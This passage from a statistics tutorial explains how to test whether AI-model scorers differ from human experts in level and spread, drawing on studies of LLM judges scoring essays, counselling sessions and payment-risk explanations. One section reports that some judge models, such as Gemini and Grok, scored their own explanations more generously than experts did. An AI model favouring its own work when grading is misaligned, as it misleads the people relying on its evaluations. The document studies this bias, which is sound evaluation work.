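An ordinal model drops the assumption of equal steps. It supposes that quality varies continuously and that a set of thresholds, which the analysis estimates from the data, separates each score from the next. The usual form is:

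log-odds of a score above k = quality of the essay + leniency of the scorer − threshold k

Thresholds can lie close together at one end of the scale and far apart at the other. Leniency comes out in log-odds, not points, so it helps readers if the researchers translate it back, for instance into each scorer's chance of giving an average essay a 7 or more. (Many-facet Rasch models belong to the same family.)

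The simple ordinal model assumes that a lenient scorer lowers every threshold by the same amount. The AI model in the example is lenient with weak essays and slightly strict with the best one, so it would need separate thresholds, and ten essays are far too few to estimate them. Kiuchi and colleagues used ordinal mixed models to check their main comparison of AI counsellors, and the direction of the results mostly held. When the ordinal model and the means agree, the means are easier to explain.

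### Showing that two scorers are equivalent

A large p-value doesn't show that two scorers are interchangeable. It may only mean that the study was too small or the test too weak. The unpaired test on the ten essays found no significant difference, but its interval ran from −0.67 to 2.67, so the data were compatible with an offset of two and a half points on a ten-point scale. When Kiuchi and colleagues found no significant difference between two AI counsellors' ratings, they added that the result "was not an equivalence test".

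To show that two scorers are equivalent, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference in either direction that they are willing to ignore. This sets an upper and a lower limit. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST), one for whether the true difference is below the upper limit and the other for whether it is above the lower limit. If both are significant at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference is small enough to ignore. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one tail.

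For the ten essays, the 90% interval is 0.33 to 1.67. This extends beyond a margin of half a point either way, so the scorers are not shown to be equivalent. They would be with a margin of two points, but few students would accept two points out of ten as negligible. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, there is good reason to fix it before seeing the scores.

A real difference can still fall within the equivalence margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two AI systems that adjust sound. The mean difference was 0.115 on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval is above zero, so one system probably scored slightly higher, but it is within the chosen margin of 0.25, so the paper could still call the two equivalent.

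Choosing the margin is the hard part, and researchers justify it in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and partly because human raters usually disagree by more. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compared exam questions from different sources, also used 0.2 standard deviations, because a margin of 0.1 standard deviations would require impractically large samples.

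Another approach bases the margin on how much people differ among themselves. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether replacing one human annotator with a language model changes the agreement within the group, and sets the margin at a fraction of the typical variability between humans. For score level, the margin would be a fraction of the usual gap between two experts' average scores. This is realistic, since nobody can expect a model to match experts more closely than they match each other, but it also makes the test easier to pass when the experts disagree more.

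If only leniency matters, for example because a lenient model would let unsafe work through while a strict one would only cause some extra checking, a single one-sided test is enough. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses one to decide whether a model can join a panel of human annotators, so a model that increases the panel's agreement passes. It also offers an equivalence test, which such a model can fail, for cases where the labels should preserve the natural variation in human judgement.

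### The size of the offset and the 0.15 flag

A p-value depends on both the size of an offset and the amount of data. Kucia and colleagues compared five models' scores with human scores on nearly 40,000 essays, and every model's average offset on every essay collection was significant at p < .001. One of those offsets was −0.05 on a scale of 1 to 6, which would hardly matter in practice.

The clearest way to report size is in points on the scale, with a confidence interval. To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide the difference by a standard deviation, which gives the standardised mean difference. Caldwell (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, names the choice of denominator as one of its two main problems. In the ten-essay example, the same one-point offset gives three quite different figures:

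| Denominator | Value | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's standard deviation | 2.22 | 0.45 |
| Root of the average of the two variances | 1.78 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of the ten differences | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The second figure is higher than the first only because the model's scores are compressed, which shrinks the denominator. The third is useful for planning a study, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a share of the spread in essay scores. Caldwell also points out that these figures run too high in small samples. Correcting for this would lower 0.56 to slightly above 0.5.

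For automated essay scoring, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) treats a standardised difference between machine and human averages as acceptable if it is below 0.15. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that this rule of thumb is widely used and that people calculate the difference with either of the first two denominators.

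Both 0.56 and 0.45 are far over the limit, which equals about 0.3 points on this scale. But dividing the interval around the offset by 1.78 gives a range of about 0.10 to 1.03, so the ten essays suggest that the model is lenient but aren't quite enough to rule out an offset within the limit.

*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from the US testing organisation ETS, treats thresholds such as 0.15 as checkpoints in a wider decision, not "go/no-go" gates, and calls for stricter ones when more depends on the test. It also recommends comparing average expert and model scores within subgroups of test takers, commonly with a limit of 0.10 or 0.15, because a model can match the experts overall while being lenient to one group and severe to another. Those subgroups are often small, so ETS advises looking at confidence intervals for them too.

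A small standardised difference doesn't guarantee good scoring. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a difference of only 0.01 and a high weighted kappa of 0.86, but the machine scores predicted poorly the average score that human raters would give.

### Testing many models or criteria

Studies usually make more than one comparison. Kiuchi and colleagues compared four systems with the expert panel on five qualities, which makes 20 comparisons. If none of the offsets were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 64%.

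Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose the ten essays were scored on five criteria, with p-values of .004, .011, .023, .035 and .30. The smallest has to be below .05/5 = .01, the next below .05/4 = .0125 and the third below .05/3 = .017. The first two pass. The third doesn't, although it would have counted as significant on its own, so the procedure stops there and the last three results are treated as not significant.

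The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and is designed to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of the reported findings. It compares the smallest p-value with .01, the second smallest with .02, and so on up to .05 for the largest. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as a finding, which here gives four of the five. The method suits a first screening of many criteria, while Holm's method is better if a single false alarm would be a serious problem.

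Either method works only if researchers count all the comparisons they made. *evalci* runs every pairwise comparison and corrects across all of them, so that nobody can report only the promising ones. Corsi and colleagues specified two groups of tests in advance, one of nine and one of fifteen, and applied Holm's method within each.

Sunkavalli used sign flips for the same purpose. Each round of flipping produced a set of chance differences between model versions, and the largest went into a reference distribution. An observed difference counted as significant only if it exceeded 99% of the values in that distribution. This method has the advantage of accounting for correlation between the tests, which is strong when all the models score the same essays.

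### How many essays it takes

The number of essays needed depends on the offset and on how much the differences vary from essay to essay. For an 80% chance of detecting an offset at the 5% level, a good approximation is:

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / offset)² + 2

With the standard deviation of 1.15 from the ten essays, this gives:

| True offset (points) | Essays needed |
|---|---|
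| 1.0 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.33 (0.15 of the expert's standard deviation) | 97 |
| 0.25 | 170 |

Detecting an offset half as large takes roughly four times as many essays. Similarly, in Sunkavalli's results, 20 essays were enough to detect four of five changes in severity between model versions with a probability of at least 0.86, but the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100.

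Showing equivalence takes no fewer essays than detecting a difference. If the model and the examiner had the same average, it would take about 60 essays to have an 80% chance of showing that their averages differ by less than 0.2 of the examiner's standard deviation, and about 230 to show that they differ by less than 0.1.

Kucia and colleagues estimated minimum sample sizes directly from their data. For each combination of model, prompt, essay collection and criterion, they started with 5 essays, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples and checked whether the 95% interval for the mean offset excluded zero. If it didn't, they added 5 essays and repeated the check. The minimum was the first size at which the interval excluded zero, and they found one for 198 of 200 combinations.

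The median number of essays needed was 5 in two of the three collections and 10 in the other. In one collection, where the models were much harsher than the human raters, the 90th percentile was also 5, the smallest size the method tries. In the other two it was about 176. The offset of −0.05 mentioned above required 515 essays in one half of its collection and 1,460 in the other, so the estimate of how many essays are needed is unstable when an offset is close to zero.

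These minimums are too low for planning a study. At the minimum sample size, the interval around the offset only just excludes zero. A new sample of the same size is about as likely to give a smaller offset as a larger one, so it would fail to detect the real difference roughly half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a study needs about twice as many essays.

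## When models score higher or lower than experts

Many real models are lenient, like the one in the ten-essay example. Others are severe, and the same model can be lenient on some rubric criteria and severe on others. As before, a positive difference means that the model scored higher.

### Lenient models: payment risk and counselling

The merchant-risk study comes from Visa's research arm. Card networks sort businesses into categories, such as grocery stores and telemarketing, and some categories bring far more fraud and disputed payments than others. Five models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, Perplexity Sonar, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each wrote a set of explanations of why a category carries its level of risk, from very low to very high. Each model then scored all five sets, including its own, ten times on a ten-point scale. Twenty-six professionals from a payment network scored the same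 sets with the same rubric, without knowing which model had written each one.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* reports that the models gave scores averaging 0.46 points higher than the experts' scores. The models' scores were higher in 23 of the 25 pairings of a scoring model with a writing model. In a second round, the models saw labels such as "Expert 1" instead of each other's names, and the average difference hardly changed, at +0.43.

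Some models were especially lenient when scoring their own explanations. Gemini scored its own 1.14 points above the experts' average and Grok scored its own 1.03 points above, while GPT-5.1 scored its own 0.01 points below. But self-preference isn't the main cause of the leniency, since leaving out the five self-scores only lowers the average difference to about +0.42.

The weak point is the small number of items, since all 25 pairings rest on five pieces of work and one panel from one company. The standard deviation of the experts' scores for a single set was also between 0.67 and 0.88, so quite a few of the 26 experts were probably at least as generous as the average model.

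In the counselling study, Kiuchi and colleagues found larger differences on a shorter scale. The 15 experts and four models rated the simulated sessions from 1 to 5 on qualities taken from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. All four models gave scores well above the experts' for overall quality and for "softening sustain talk", which means responding well when a client argues for staying as they are.

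| Model | Overall quality | Softening sustain talk | Average of all five qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 | +1.18 | +1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 | +1.50 | +1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 | +0.93 | +0.49 |
| Fable 5 | +1.37 | +0.99 | +0.69 |

Gemini's +1.93 is nearly half the four-point range of a 1-to-5 scale. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same as the experts on two other qualities, encouraging clients to talk about change (−0.08) and working with them as partners (−0.02), so a single figure would not describe its leniency well.

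The written comments give some idea of why the scores differed. The models often gave credit for respectful wording, an orderly structure and a quick move to planning, while the experts complained about counsellors who gave too many directions and responded to emotions only superficially. This difference mattered most for the weakest counsellor, GPT-4-turbo with minimal instructions. The experts gave its sessions 2.39 for overall quality and GPT-5.5 gave them 4.61. When the same counsellor followed a structured procedure, the experts' average rose to 3.22 and GPT-5.5's fell to 4.14, so they also disagreed about which version was better.

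The panel is a poor reference for softening sustain talk, where the reliability of a single expert's rating was only 0.03. Kiuchi and colleagues point out that the simulated clients rarely resisted, so the counsellors had few chances to show the skill, and a scorer could easily give a high mark because nothing had gone wrong. Unreliable ratings make it hard to tell which sessions were better, but they don't explain a difference of about a point in the averages. The experts' ratings of this skill had a standard deviation of about 0.86. Even if all of that came from some experts being stricter than others, the average of 15 experts would have a standard error of only about 0.22, or slightly more because some rated more sessions. A panel with formal training in the rating method might still have used the scale differently. Some of the experts were co-authors of the study, though they didn't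 know which counsellor had produced which session.

### Severe models: student essays

With student essays, the difference usually goes the other way. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit of essay scoring, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each essay gets 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 1,000. The 12 models, from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, gave only scores, with no reasoning beforehand.

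Eleven of the 12 models scored below the human reference, and the average across all 12 was 88 points below it. The table shows six of the models, with their results on the English essays in the last column.

| Model | Portuguese: difference from human scores (points out of 1,000) | Portuguese: correlation with human scores | English: average difference (% of score range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19 |
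| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18 |

All 12 correlations were between .47 and .56, but the most lenient model scored 219 points higher than the strictest. That difference is larger than the total from adding one 40-point step on every criterion.

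Part of the average of −88 could reflect generous marking on the correction websites that supplied the Portuguese scores. The English essays have a better reference because two trained markers scored them. Eleven models scored four sets of these essays, which had different tasks and scales, and every model's average was below the human average on all four. The differences ranged from about 1% to 42% of the score range. The models used a condensed version of the official scoring guides, so some of their severity may come from what was left out.

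The models also differed from each other far more than the two trained markers did. Within each set, the strictest and most lenient models were 15% to 33% of the range apart, while the two markers were about 1% apart. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the extremes of 11 scorers will normally be further apart than two scorers. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the one for the models' severity was 8 to 15 times the one implied by the gap between the two markers.

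Kucia and colleagues also found that models scored lower than the experts, using different models and mostly different essays. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, all of which anyone can download, with two styles of prompt on three essay collections. The average difference was negative in all 30 combinations, ranging from −0.05 on a scale of 1 to 6 to −1.57 on a scale of 1 to 5.

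One possible reason is missing context. The Estonian prompt described earlier told the model that a ninth-grader had written the essay, but Kucia and colleagues didn't tell their models the writers' age, level of schooling or first language. They suggest that the models may have judged the essays by the standard of an ideal native speaker. Human markers usually adjust for a writer's background. The study didn't test this explanation, though adding one sentence about the writer to the prompt would be an easy way to do so.

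### Strict on grammar, generous with ideas

A model can score higher than humans on some criteria and lower on others, and an average over the whole rubric can hide this. The next table shows how Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with the human scores, did on seven criteria from two collections of essays by learners of English. Both collections use a scale of 1 to 5. The short prompt only named the criteria and the scale, while the full rubric also described what earns each score.

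| Collection and criterion | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| DREsS: content | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| DREsS: organization | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| DREsS: language | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| ELLIPSE: grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |

The difference of about a point on grammar is very large, around one and a half standard deviations of the human scores. Kucia and colleagues think the human markers forgave mistakes as long as the message was clear, while the model scored mainly on correctness. They compared the model with a single agreed score per essay, so they couldn't check how much individual markers differed in strictness. Some markers may have been as strict about grammar as the model.

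*Judging the Judges*, a study presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, compared a model with one human expert on an English language arts assessment. The model was as severe as the expert overall, but it was relatively lenient on how well students developed their ideas and more severe on language conventions. This pattern could partly reflect the expert's own priorities, although Kucia and colleagues found the same one with other essays and markers.

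The choice of criteria can therefore determine whether a model looks severe. With the short prompt, Llama's average difference was −0.66 on ELLIPSE, where five of the six criteria concern language, and −0.19 on DREsS, where only one of the three does.

Models may have been lenient in the payment and counselling studies and severe with student essays partly because they give a lot of weight to polish. Text written by AI is nearly always fluent and correct, whereas learners' essays contain many mistakes. This is a guess, since no study here had the same experts and models score both kinds of text, and models aren't always lenient with AI-written work.

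### When AI systems produced the work

*SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents respond after hackers break into a computer system. Three models, one each from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, judged the agents' work at a series of checkpoints. A security expert then graded a sample of 60 checkpoints, with ten attempts at each, without seeing the models' scores. The models were slightly stricter than the expert but agreed with the expert very closely, with a correlation of 0.96 and an average absolute gap of 0.15 points. The three models differed from each other mainly in strictness, and GPT gave the lowest scores. None of them noticeably favoured agents from its own family, whereas Gemini and Grok did in the merchant-risk study.

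The models graded slightly more strictly than the expert, which is reassuring for a benchmark because the published results are less likely to overstate what the agents can do. But the comparison used only one expert, and the same models might have looked lenient next to a stricter one.

In *PsychAgent*, Gemini 3 and two human raters scored 522 counselling dialogues by three AI counsellors on four qualities, from 1 to 5. Gemini's average scores were close to those of both human raters, but the differences were larger for some counsellors. Compared with the first human rater, Gemini scored Qwen3-Max higher (+0.096) and TheraMind lower (−0.170). These differences cancelled out in the overall figure of −0.022.

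Differences in how the evaluators scored affected the gap between the two counsellors, Qwen3-Max and TheraMind. The first human rater put Qwen3-Max 0.20 points ahead, the second put it 0.38 ahead, and Gemini put it 0.47 ahead. All three ranked the counsellors in the same order, but Gemini's gap was more than twice the first rater's. Both human raters were graduate students with some training in psychology, so the study can't show whether Gemini was harsher on TheraMind than an experienced counsellor would have been.

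In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people completed short tasks with help from an AI model from one of two families. A model judge and three human raters then scored samples of the results with the same rubrics. The judge was more lenient than the raters with work from both families, and the gap was larger for one of them.

| Model that helped | Judge's average | Human average | Difference |
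|---|---|---|---|
| GPT family | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude family | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.16 |

The gap between the families was 0.12 points in the human raters' scores and 0.29 in the judge's. The judge also agreed poorly with the raters about which pieces were better, with an average correlation of 0.30 across the three tasks. The raters weren't described as experts.

*EuroExec* (2026), a test of how well models handle the decisions of European executives, is the clearest example of a model scoring higher or lower than experts depending on the system being scored. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored the best systems higher than the human evaluators did and the worst systems lower. Its scores still correlated better with the evaluators' scores than those did with each other, which the paper attributes to the model's wider spread of scores. But a wider spread alone doesn't raise a correlation, so the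 model must also have separated strong and weak systems more consistently than individual evaluators did.

The largest recent comparison of grading methods mostly leaves out direction. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, tested five models on four sets of expert-graded work. Three of the sets consisted of AI output. Their main measure is the average size of the gap between the model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale and ignoring the sign. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with the ordinary rubric in a single prompt:

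| Work | Human reference | Average gap (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Two or three expert graders per essay | 13.4 |
| 48 AI answers about biology techniques | Three biologists with doctorates | 12.0 |
| 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA online | One of three biologists with doctorates | 3.8 |
| 596 AI replies to harmful requests | Three people's yes-or-no verdicts, added up | 9.8 |

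These figures limit how lenient or severe GPT-4.1 could have been, though they don't show which it was. The average signed difference can't be larger than the average unsigned one (in the ten-essay example they are 1.0 and 1.2), so GPT-4.1's scores were on average at most 13.4% of the scale too high or too low on the school essays, and at most 3.8% on the DNA task. Ten of Sunkavalli's 11 models were more than 13.4% away from the human markers on at least two of the four English sets, so GPT-4.1's smaller offset suggests that large offsets are not inevitable when models score essays.

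The reference scores in the RAND report vary in quality. On the DNA task, a single biologist graded each attempt, so the score used to judge the models partly reflects that person's strictness. The five models were also fairly old, and the largest were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

### What changes a model's level

Sunkavalli's audit changed one thing at a time to see what affected the models' severity. First, eleven models rescored some of the essays using a paraphrased rubric. Sunkavalli ranked the models from strictest to most lenient under each wording and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that stayed in the same order minus the share that swapped. A τ of 1 means that no pair swapped.

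For the Portuguese essays τ was .89, meaning that 3 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. For the English essays it was .56, with 12 pairs changing order, well below the .80 that Sunkavalli had required. So a claim that one model is stricter than another on the English essays holds only for a particular wording. One reason may be that most of the models were so close together that a small change in wording could reorder them. On the first English set, nine of the 11 fell within a span of 7% of the score range. The distance between the strictest and most lenient models on that set was more stable, at 33% of the range with the original wording and 26% with the paraphrase.

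Adding detail to a rubric can raise or lower a model's scores. On the essays with a single overall score, Kucia and colleagues' full rubric brought Llama 3.1 70B from −0.39 almost to zero (−0.05). On the learners' essays, which the model scored on several criteria, the full rubric made it more severe on average in both collections. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions at once may compete with each other and make the model stricter.

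Rewriting a rubric can also move a model's scores further from the human scores. Dev and colleagues had a model refine each rubric to make it clearer and more structured. On the replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average gap from the human scores then rose from 9.8% of the scale to 43.6%, while on the school essays it barely changed. The gap is unsigned, so it doesn't show how much of the rise was a shift in level.

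Switching from five sub-scores to one overall score also changed the models' severity, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. This complicates the comparison between languages, because the Portuguese rubric had five criteria and the English ones had a single overall score. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient model on the Portuguese essays and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the strictest, yet Llama was slightly stricter than Claude on the English essays. This reversal may have little to do with language, since severity across all the models moved by up to 0.84 standard deviations between the two sets of essays, about as much as the change of rubric alone could produce.

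The last change was the model version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays.

| Older version | Newer version | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

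All five changes were too large to be due to chance, and they went in different directions. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between scoring one year group and the next, the second group would have appeared to write much worse even if its essays were just as good.

When models were updated, their agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa, changed in four of the five cases. It rose when the new version was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. Sunkavalli had instead predicted that updates would shift severity without changing agreement, which would make the shifts hard to notice. A user could have seen from kappa that something had changed, but not whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

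The audit can't show what caused the shifts. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes to the models or to the software that runs them, or both, could have contributed. Users of hosted models have little control over either. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's between the Portuguese and English rounds of scoring, so the audit has no English results for it.

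## How to test for a difference in score spread

In the ten-essay example, the variance is 4.93 for the expert's scores and 1.38 for the model's. The ratio is 3.58, so the expert's standard deviation is about 1.9 times the model's. This difference is not significant under the best-known tests for comparing variances, because they assume independent samples and both scorers read the same essays.

### Why the usual tests miss the difference

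The F test divides one variance by the other and calculates how often chance alone would produce a ratio at least that far from 1. For two sets of ten scores, a ratio of 3.58 gives a p-value of about .07, and the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from 0.9 to 14.4.

Levene's test takes each score's absolute distance from its own column's mean and runs an unpaired t-test on those distances. The Brown–Forsythe test uses the median instead, which works better when scores are lopsided. In the example, the expert's scores are on average 1.8 points from their median, and the model's are 1.0 point from theirs. This gives t = 1.99 and a p-value of about .06.

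All three tests assume two unrelated samples, and *Tests for equality of variances between two samples* states that the F test is not appropriate for paired data. A batch with both terrible and brilliant essays will raise both scorers' variances, and a batch of middling essays will lower them. When the scores are as highly correlated as they are here, the two variances rise and fall almost together, so their ratio changes much less from batch to batch than the F test assumes. As a result, the test requires stronger evidence than necessary to detect a difference in spread.

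### The Pitman–Morgan test

Two statisticians, Pitman and Morgan, published papers in 1939 that gave the standard test for paired scores. It relies on a short piece of algebra. Write M for the model's score on an essay and E for the expert's, and take the covariance (the unscaled version of a correlation) between their difference and their sum:

cov(M − E, M + E) = var(M) + cov(M, E) − cov(E, M) − var(E) = var(M) − var(E)

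The two middle terms cancel. If the variances are equal, the covariance is zero, and so is the correlation between differences and sums. Testing for equal variances therefore means testing whether this correlation is zero.

For the ten essays, the sums are 7, 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 13, 14, 16 and 17, and the differences fall from 3 to −1 as the sums rise. The correlation between them is −.92, and the usual test of a correlation gives t = −6.5 on 8 degrees of freedom (p ≈ .0002). The 95% interval for the ratio of standard deviations is 1.5 to 2.4.

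García-Pérez (2013), in *Statistical criteria for parallel tests*, writes the same statistic in a form that shows where the extra power comes from:

t = √(n − 2) × (var(M) − var(E)) / (2 sₘsₑ√(1 − r²))

Here r is the correlation between the two scorers' scores. With r = 0.95, the square root in the denominator is 0.30, so t is more than three times as large as it would be for uncorrelated scores. With no correlation, the same two variances would give t = −1.9 and p = .09.

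*Tests for equality of variances between two samples* gives an example in which two lecturers shared the marking of 32 students' work and both marked six of the pieces. Both averaged 61.2 on those six, so a test of score level would have found no difference. But their standard deviations were 6.1 and 8.1, and the Pitman–Morgan test gave p = .078. For the 26 pieces that only one lecturer marked, the Brown–Forsythe test gave p = .061. The paper proposes a t-test on distances from the median that uses both sets of data, and this gave p = .028. Designs like this are common when experts are scarce, and leaving out either set would waste data.

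### When the scores don't follow a bell curve

Tests of means become more trustworthy as the number of essays grows, because averages of many scores tend towards a bell curve whatever the distribution of the scores. The usual tests of variances don't have this protection because they depend on kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, as Boos and Brownie (2004) explain in *Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion*. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If the scores have a kurtosis of 5, a one-sided F test that should wrongly find a difference 5% of the time does so 12.2% of the time, even in very large samples.

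The Pitman–Morgan test has a similar weakness. *Robustness properties of the Pitman-Morgan test* (2003) shows that it is the best available test when the paired scores follow a bell curve, but that otherwise its false alarm rate is wrong in both moderate and large samples. A single unusual pair can also greatly influence the result, as one rider does in data on how long eight beginner riders took to ride and to imagine riding. The data are in *Paired Data Analysis* (Champely, 2018), the manual for a package in the statistics program R.

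Short scales limit the problem because they cut off the tails. The expert's ten scores have a kurtosis of 2.0 and the model's 1.6, both well below 3. A few blank scripts scoring zero on a scale of 0 to 1,000 would be more worrying.

Several tests try to keep the advantage of pairing without relying on a bell curve:

| Test | What it does | Result for the ten essays | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch | Correlates the ranks of differences and sums | Correlation −.93 | .0001 |
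| Robust regression of differences on sums | Allows the scatter to change along the line | t = −5.7 | .0004 |
| Grambsch | Multiplies each essay's centred sum and difference, and tests whether the products average zero | −2.6 | .01 |
| Paired test on absolute deviations | Compares the two scores' distances from their medians, essay by essay | t = 3.2 | .01 |

The last of these uses the same distances as Brown–Forsythe but pairs them, and that change alone lowers the p-value from .06 to .01. Grambsch's p-value comes from the normal distribution, which makes it too small for a sample of ten essays. A t distribution would give about .03.

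None of these methods is perfect. Wilcox (1990), in *Comparing the Variances of Two Dependent Groups*, found that McCulloch's test was the most powerful of several but not always reliable, and concluded that there was no satisfactory solution yet. Bonett and Seier (2003), in *Statistical Inference for a Ratio of Dispersions Using Paired Samples*, responded with a confidence interval for the ratio of the two sets of scores' average distances from the median (1.8 in the example). They report that it works well in small samples with realistic departures from a bell curve.

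A variance test is a poor way to choose between tests of means. Boos and Brownie quote George Box, who in 1953 compared the practice to putting to sea in a rowing boat to find out whether it is calm enough for an ocean liner. The paired t-test doesn't need equal variances, since it uses only the differences within pairs.

### Testing level and spread together

The Bradley–Blackwood test checks at once whether two scorers have the same mean and the same variance. It fits a straight line that predicts the difference between each essay's two scores from their sum. If the means and variances are equal, the true line has an intercept and slope of zero.

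The squared differences for the ten essays add up to 22. After fitting the line, the squared errors that remain add up to only 1.92. The test statistic is:

F = ((22 − 1.92) / 2) / (1.92 / 8) = 42

The p-value is below .0001 on 2 and 8 degrees of freedom. The scorers almost certainly differ in level, spread or both, but the F test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

*A decomposition of the Bradley–Blackwood paired-samples omnibus test* (Hayes, O'Brien and Kinsella, 2017) shows how to split the omnibus test into two parts. In the example, the reduction of 20.08 consists of 10.00 from the difference in means and 10.08 from the slope. Dividing each part by the remaining variance of 0.24 gives 41.6 and 42.0, and F is their average. The 42.0 is the square of the Pitman–Morgan t. The 41.6 is also the square of a t-statistic, about 6.5, but that test for means assumes equal variances.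 The variances clearly aren't equal here, so the paired t-test's 2.74 is still the right figure for the difference in level.

DragonflyStats' *Regression of Differences against Sums* includes an example of how the joint test can mislead someone who cares about spread. Two clocks timed the same 20 fuses, and one clock's times were about 4% longer. The joint F is about 346, but the p-value for the difference in spread is .83, so all of the evidence for a difference between the clocks concerns the level.

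In García-Pérez's simulations, the joint test had almost the same power as running the paired t-test and the Pitman–Morgan test separately and requiring p < .025 from at least one. García-Pérez slightly prefers the joint test for its simplicity. For comparing scorers, the separate tests seem more useful, since a difference in level and a difference in spread need different corrections. (The simulations used at least 50 pairs, so they say little about samples of ten.)

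### Reading both from a Bland–Altman plot

A Bland–Altman plot shows the same results graphically. Each essay is a point, with the average of its two scores on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. The average height of the points is the difference in level, +1.0. The slope of a line fitted to the points shows the difference in spread and is zero when the variances are equal.

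In the example, the slope is −0.63, so the model's score falls by 0.63 points relative to the expert's for each extra point in an essay's average score. The predicted difference is zero at an average of about 7.5. This is the regression line from the Bradley–Blackwood test, but with each essay's two scores averaged instead of summed, which doubles the slope and leaves its t-statistic at −6.5.

The plot usually includes "limits of agreement", which are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. Here they are −1.3 and 3.3. Silveira, Vieira and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, precision, and agreement statistical tests for Bland-Altman method*, warn against the common mistake of calling two methods equivalent because most of the points fall inside the limits. Most points always fall inside, because the limits are calculated from those same points. Equivalence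 depends instead on whether the limits are narrower than a tolerance chosen on other grounds, and few examiners would tolerate an error of three points out of ten.

When there is a clear slope, horizontal limits describe the disagreement badly. Silveira and colleagues discuss two methods of measuring fat in human milk that gave equal averages, although the newer method read higher than the standard one for low-fat samples and lower for high-fat ones, much as the model does with weak and strong essays. Bland and Altman used sloping limits for these data. For the ten essays, limits drawn around the sloping line would be only about one point either side of it, so most of the disagreement can be predicted from the quality of the essay.

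### What a variance contains

A significant slope shows that two sets of scores have different spreads, but there are several possible reasons. A simple description of one scorer's score on one essay is:

score = level + b × quality + personal taste + noise

The number b is how many points the scorer adds for each unit of quality, so it describes the scorer's use of the scale. Personal taste is a stable reaction to a particular essay, such as a dislike of its style. Noise is whatever would change if the scorer marked the essay again. If the parts are unrelated, the variance of the scores is:

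variance = b² × variance of quality + variance of tastes + variance of noise

Compression normally means a smaller b. But noise also increases the variance of scores, so experts can appear more willing to use the whole scale just because their scores are noisier.

Suppose that an expert and a model both have b = 1, that essay quality has a variance of 4, and that neither scorer has any personal tastes. The expert's noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model's 0.5. The table shows the spread of each scorer's scores, and the spread when equally noisy experts average theirs.

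| Scorer | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 2.06 |
| One expert | 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 | 2.50 |
| Average of 2 experts | 4 + 1.13 = 5.13 | 2.26 |
| Average of 3 experts | 4 + 0.75 = 4.75 | 2.18 |
| Average of 15 experts | 4 + 0.15 = 4.15 | 2.04 |

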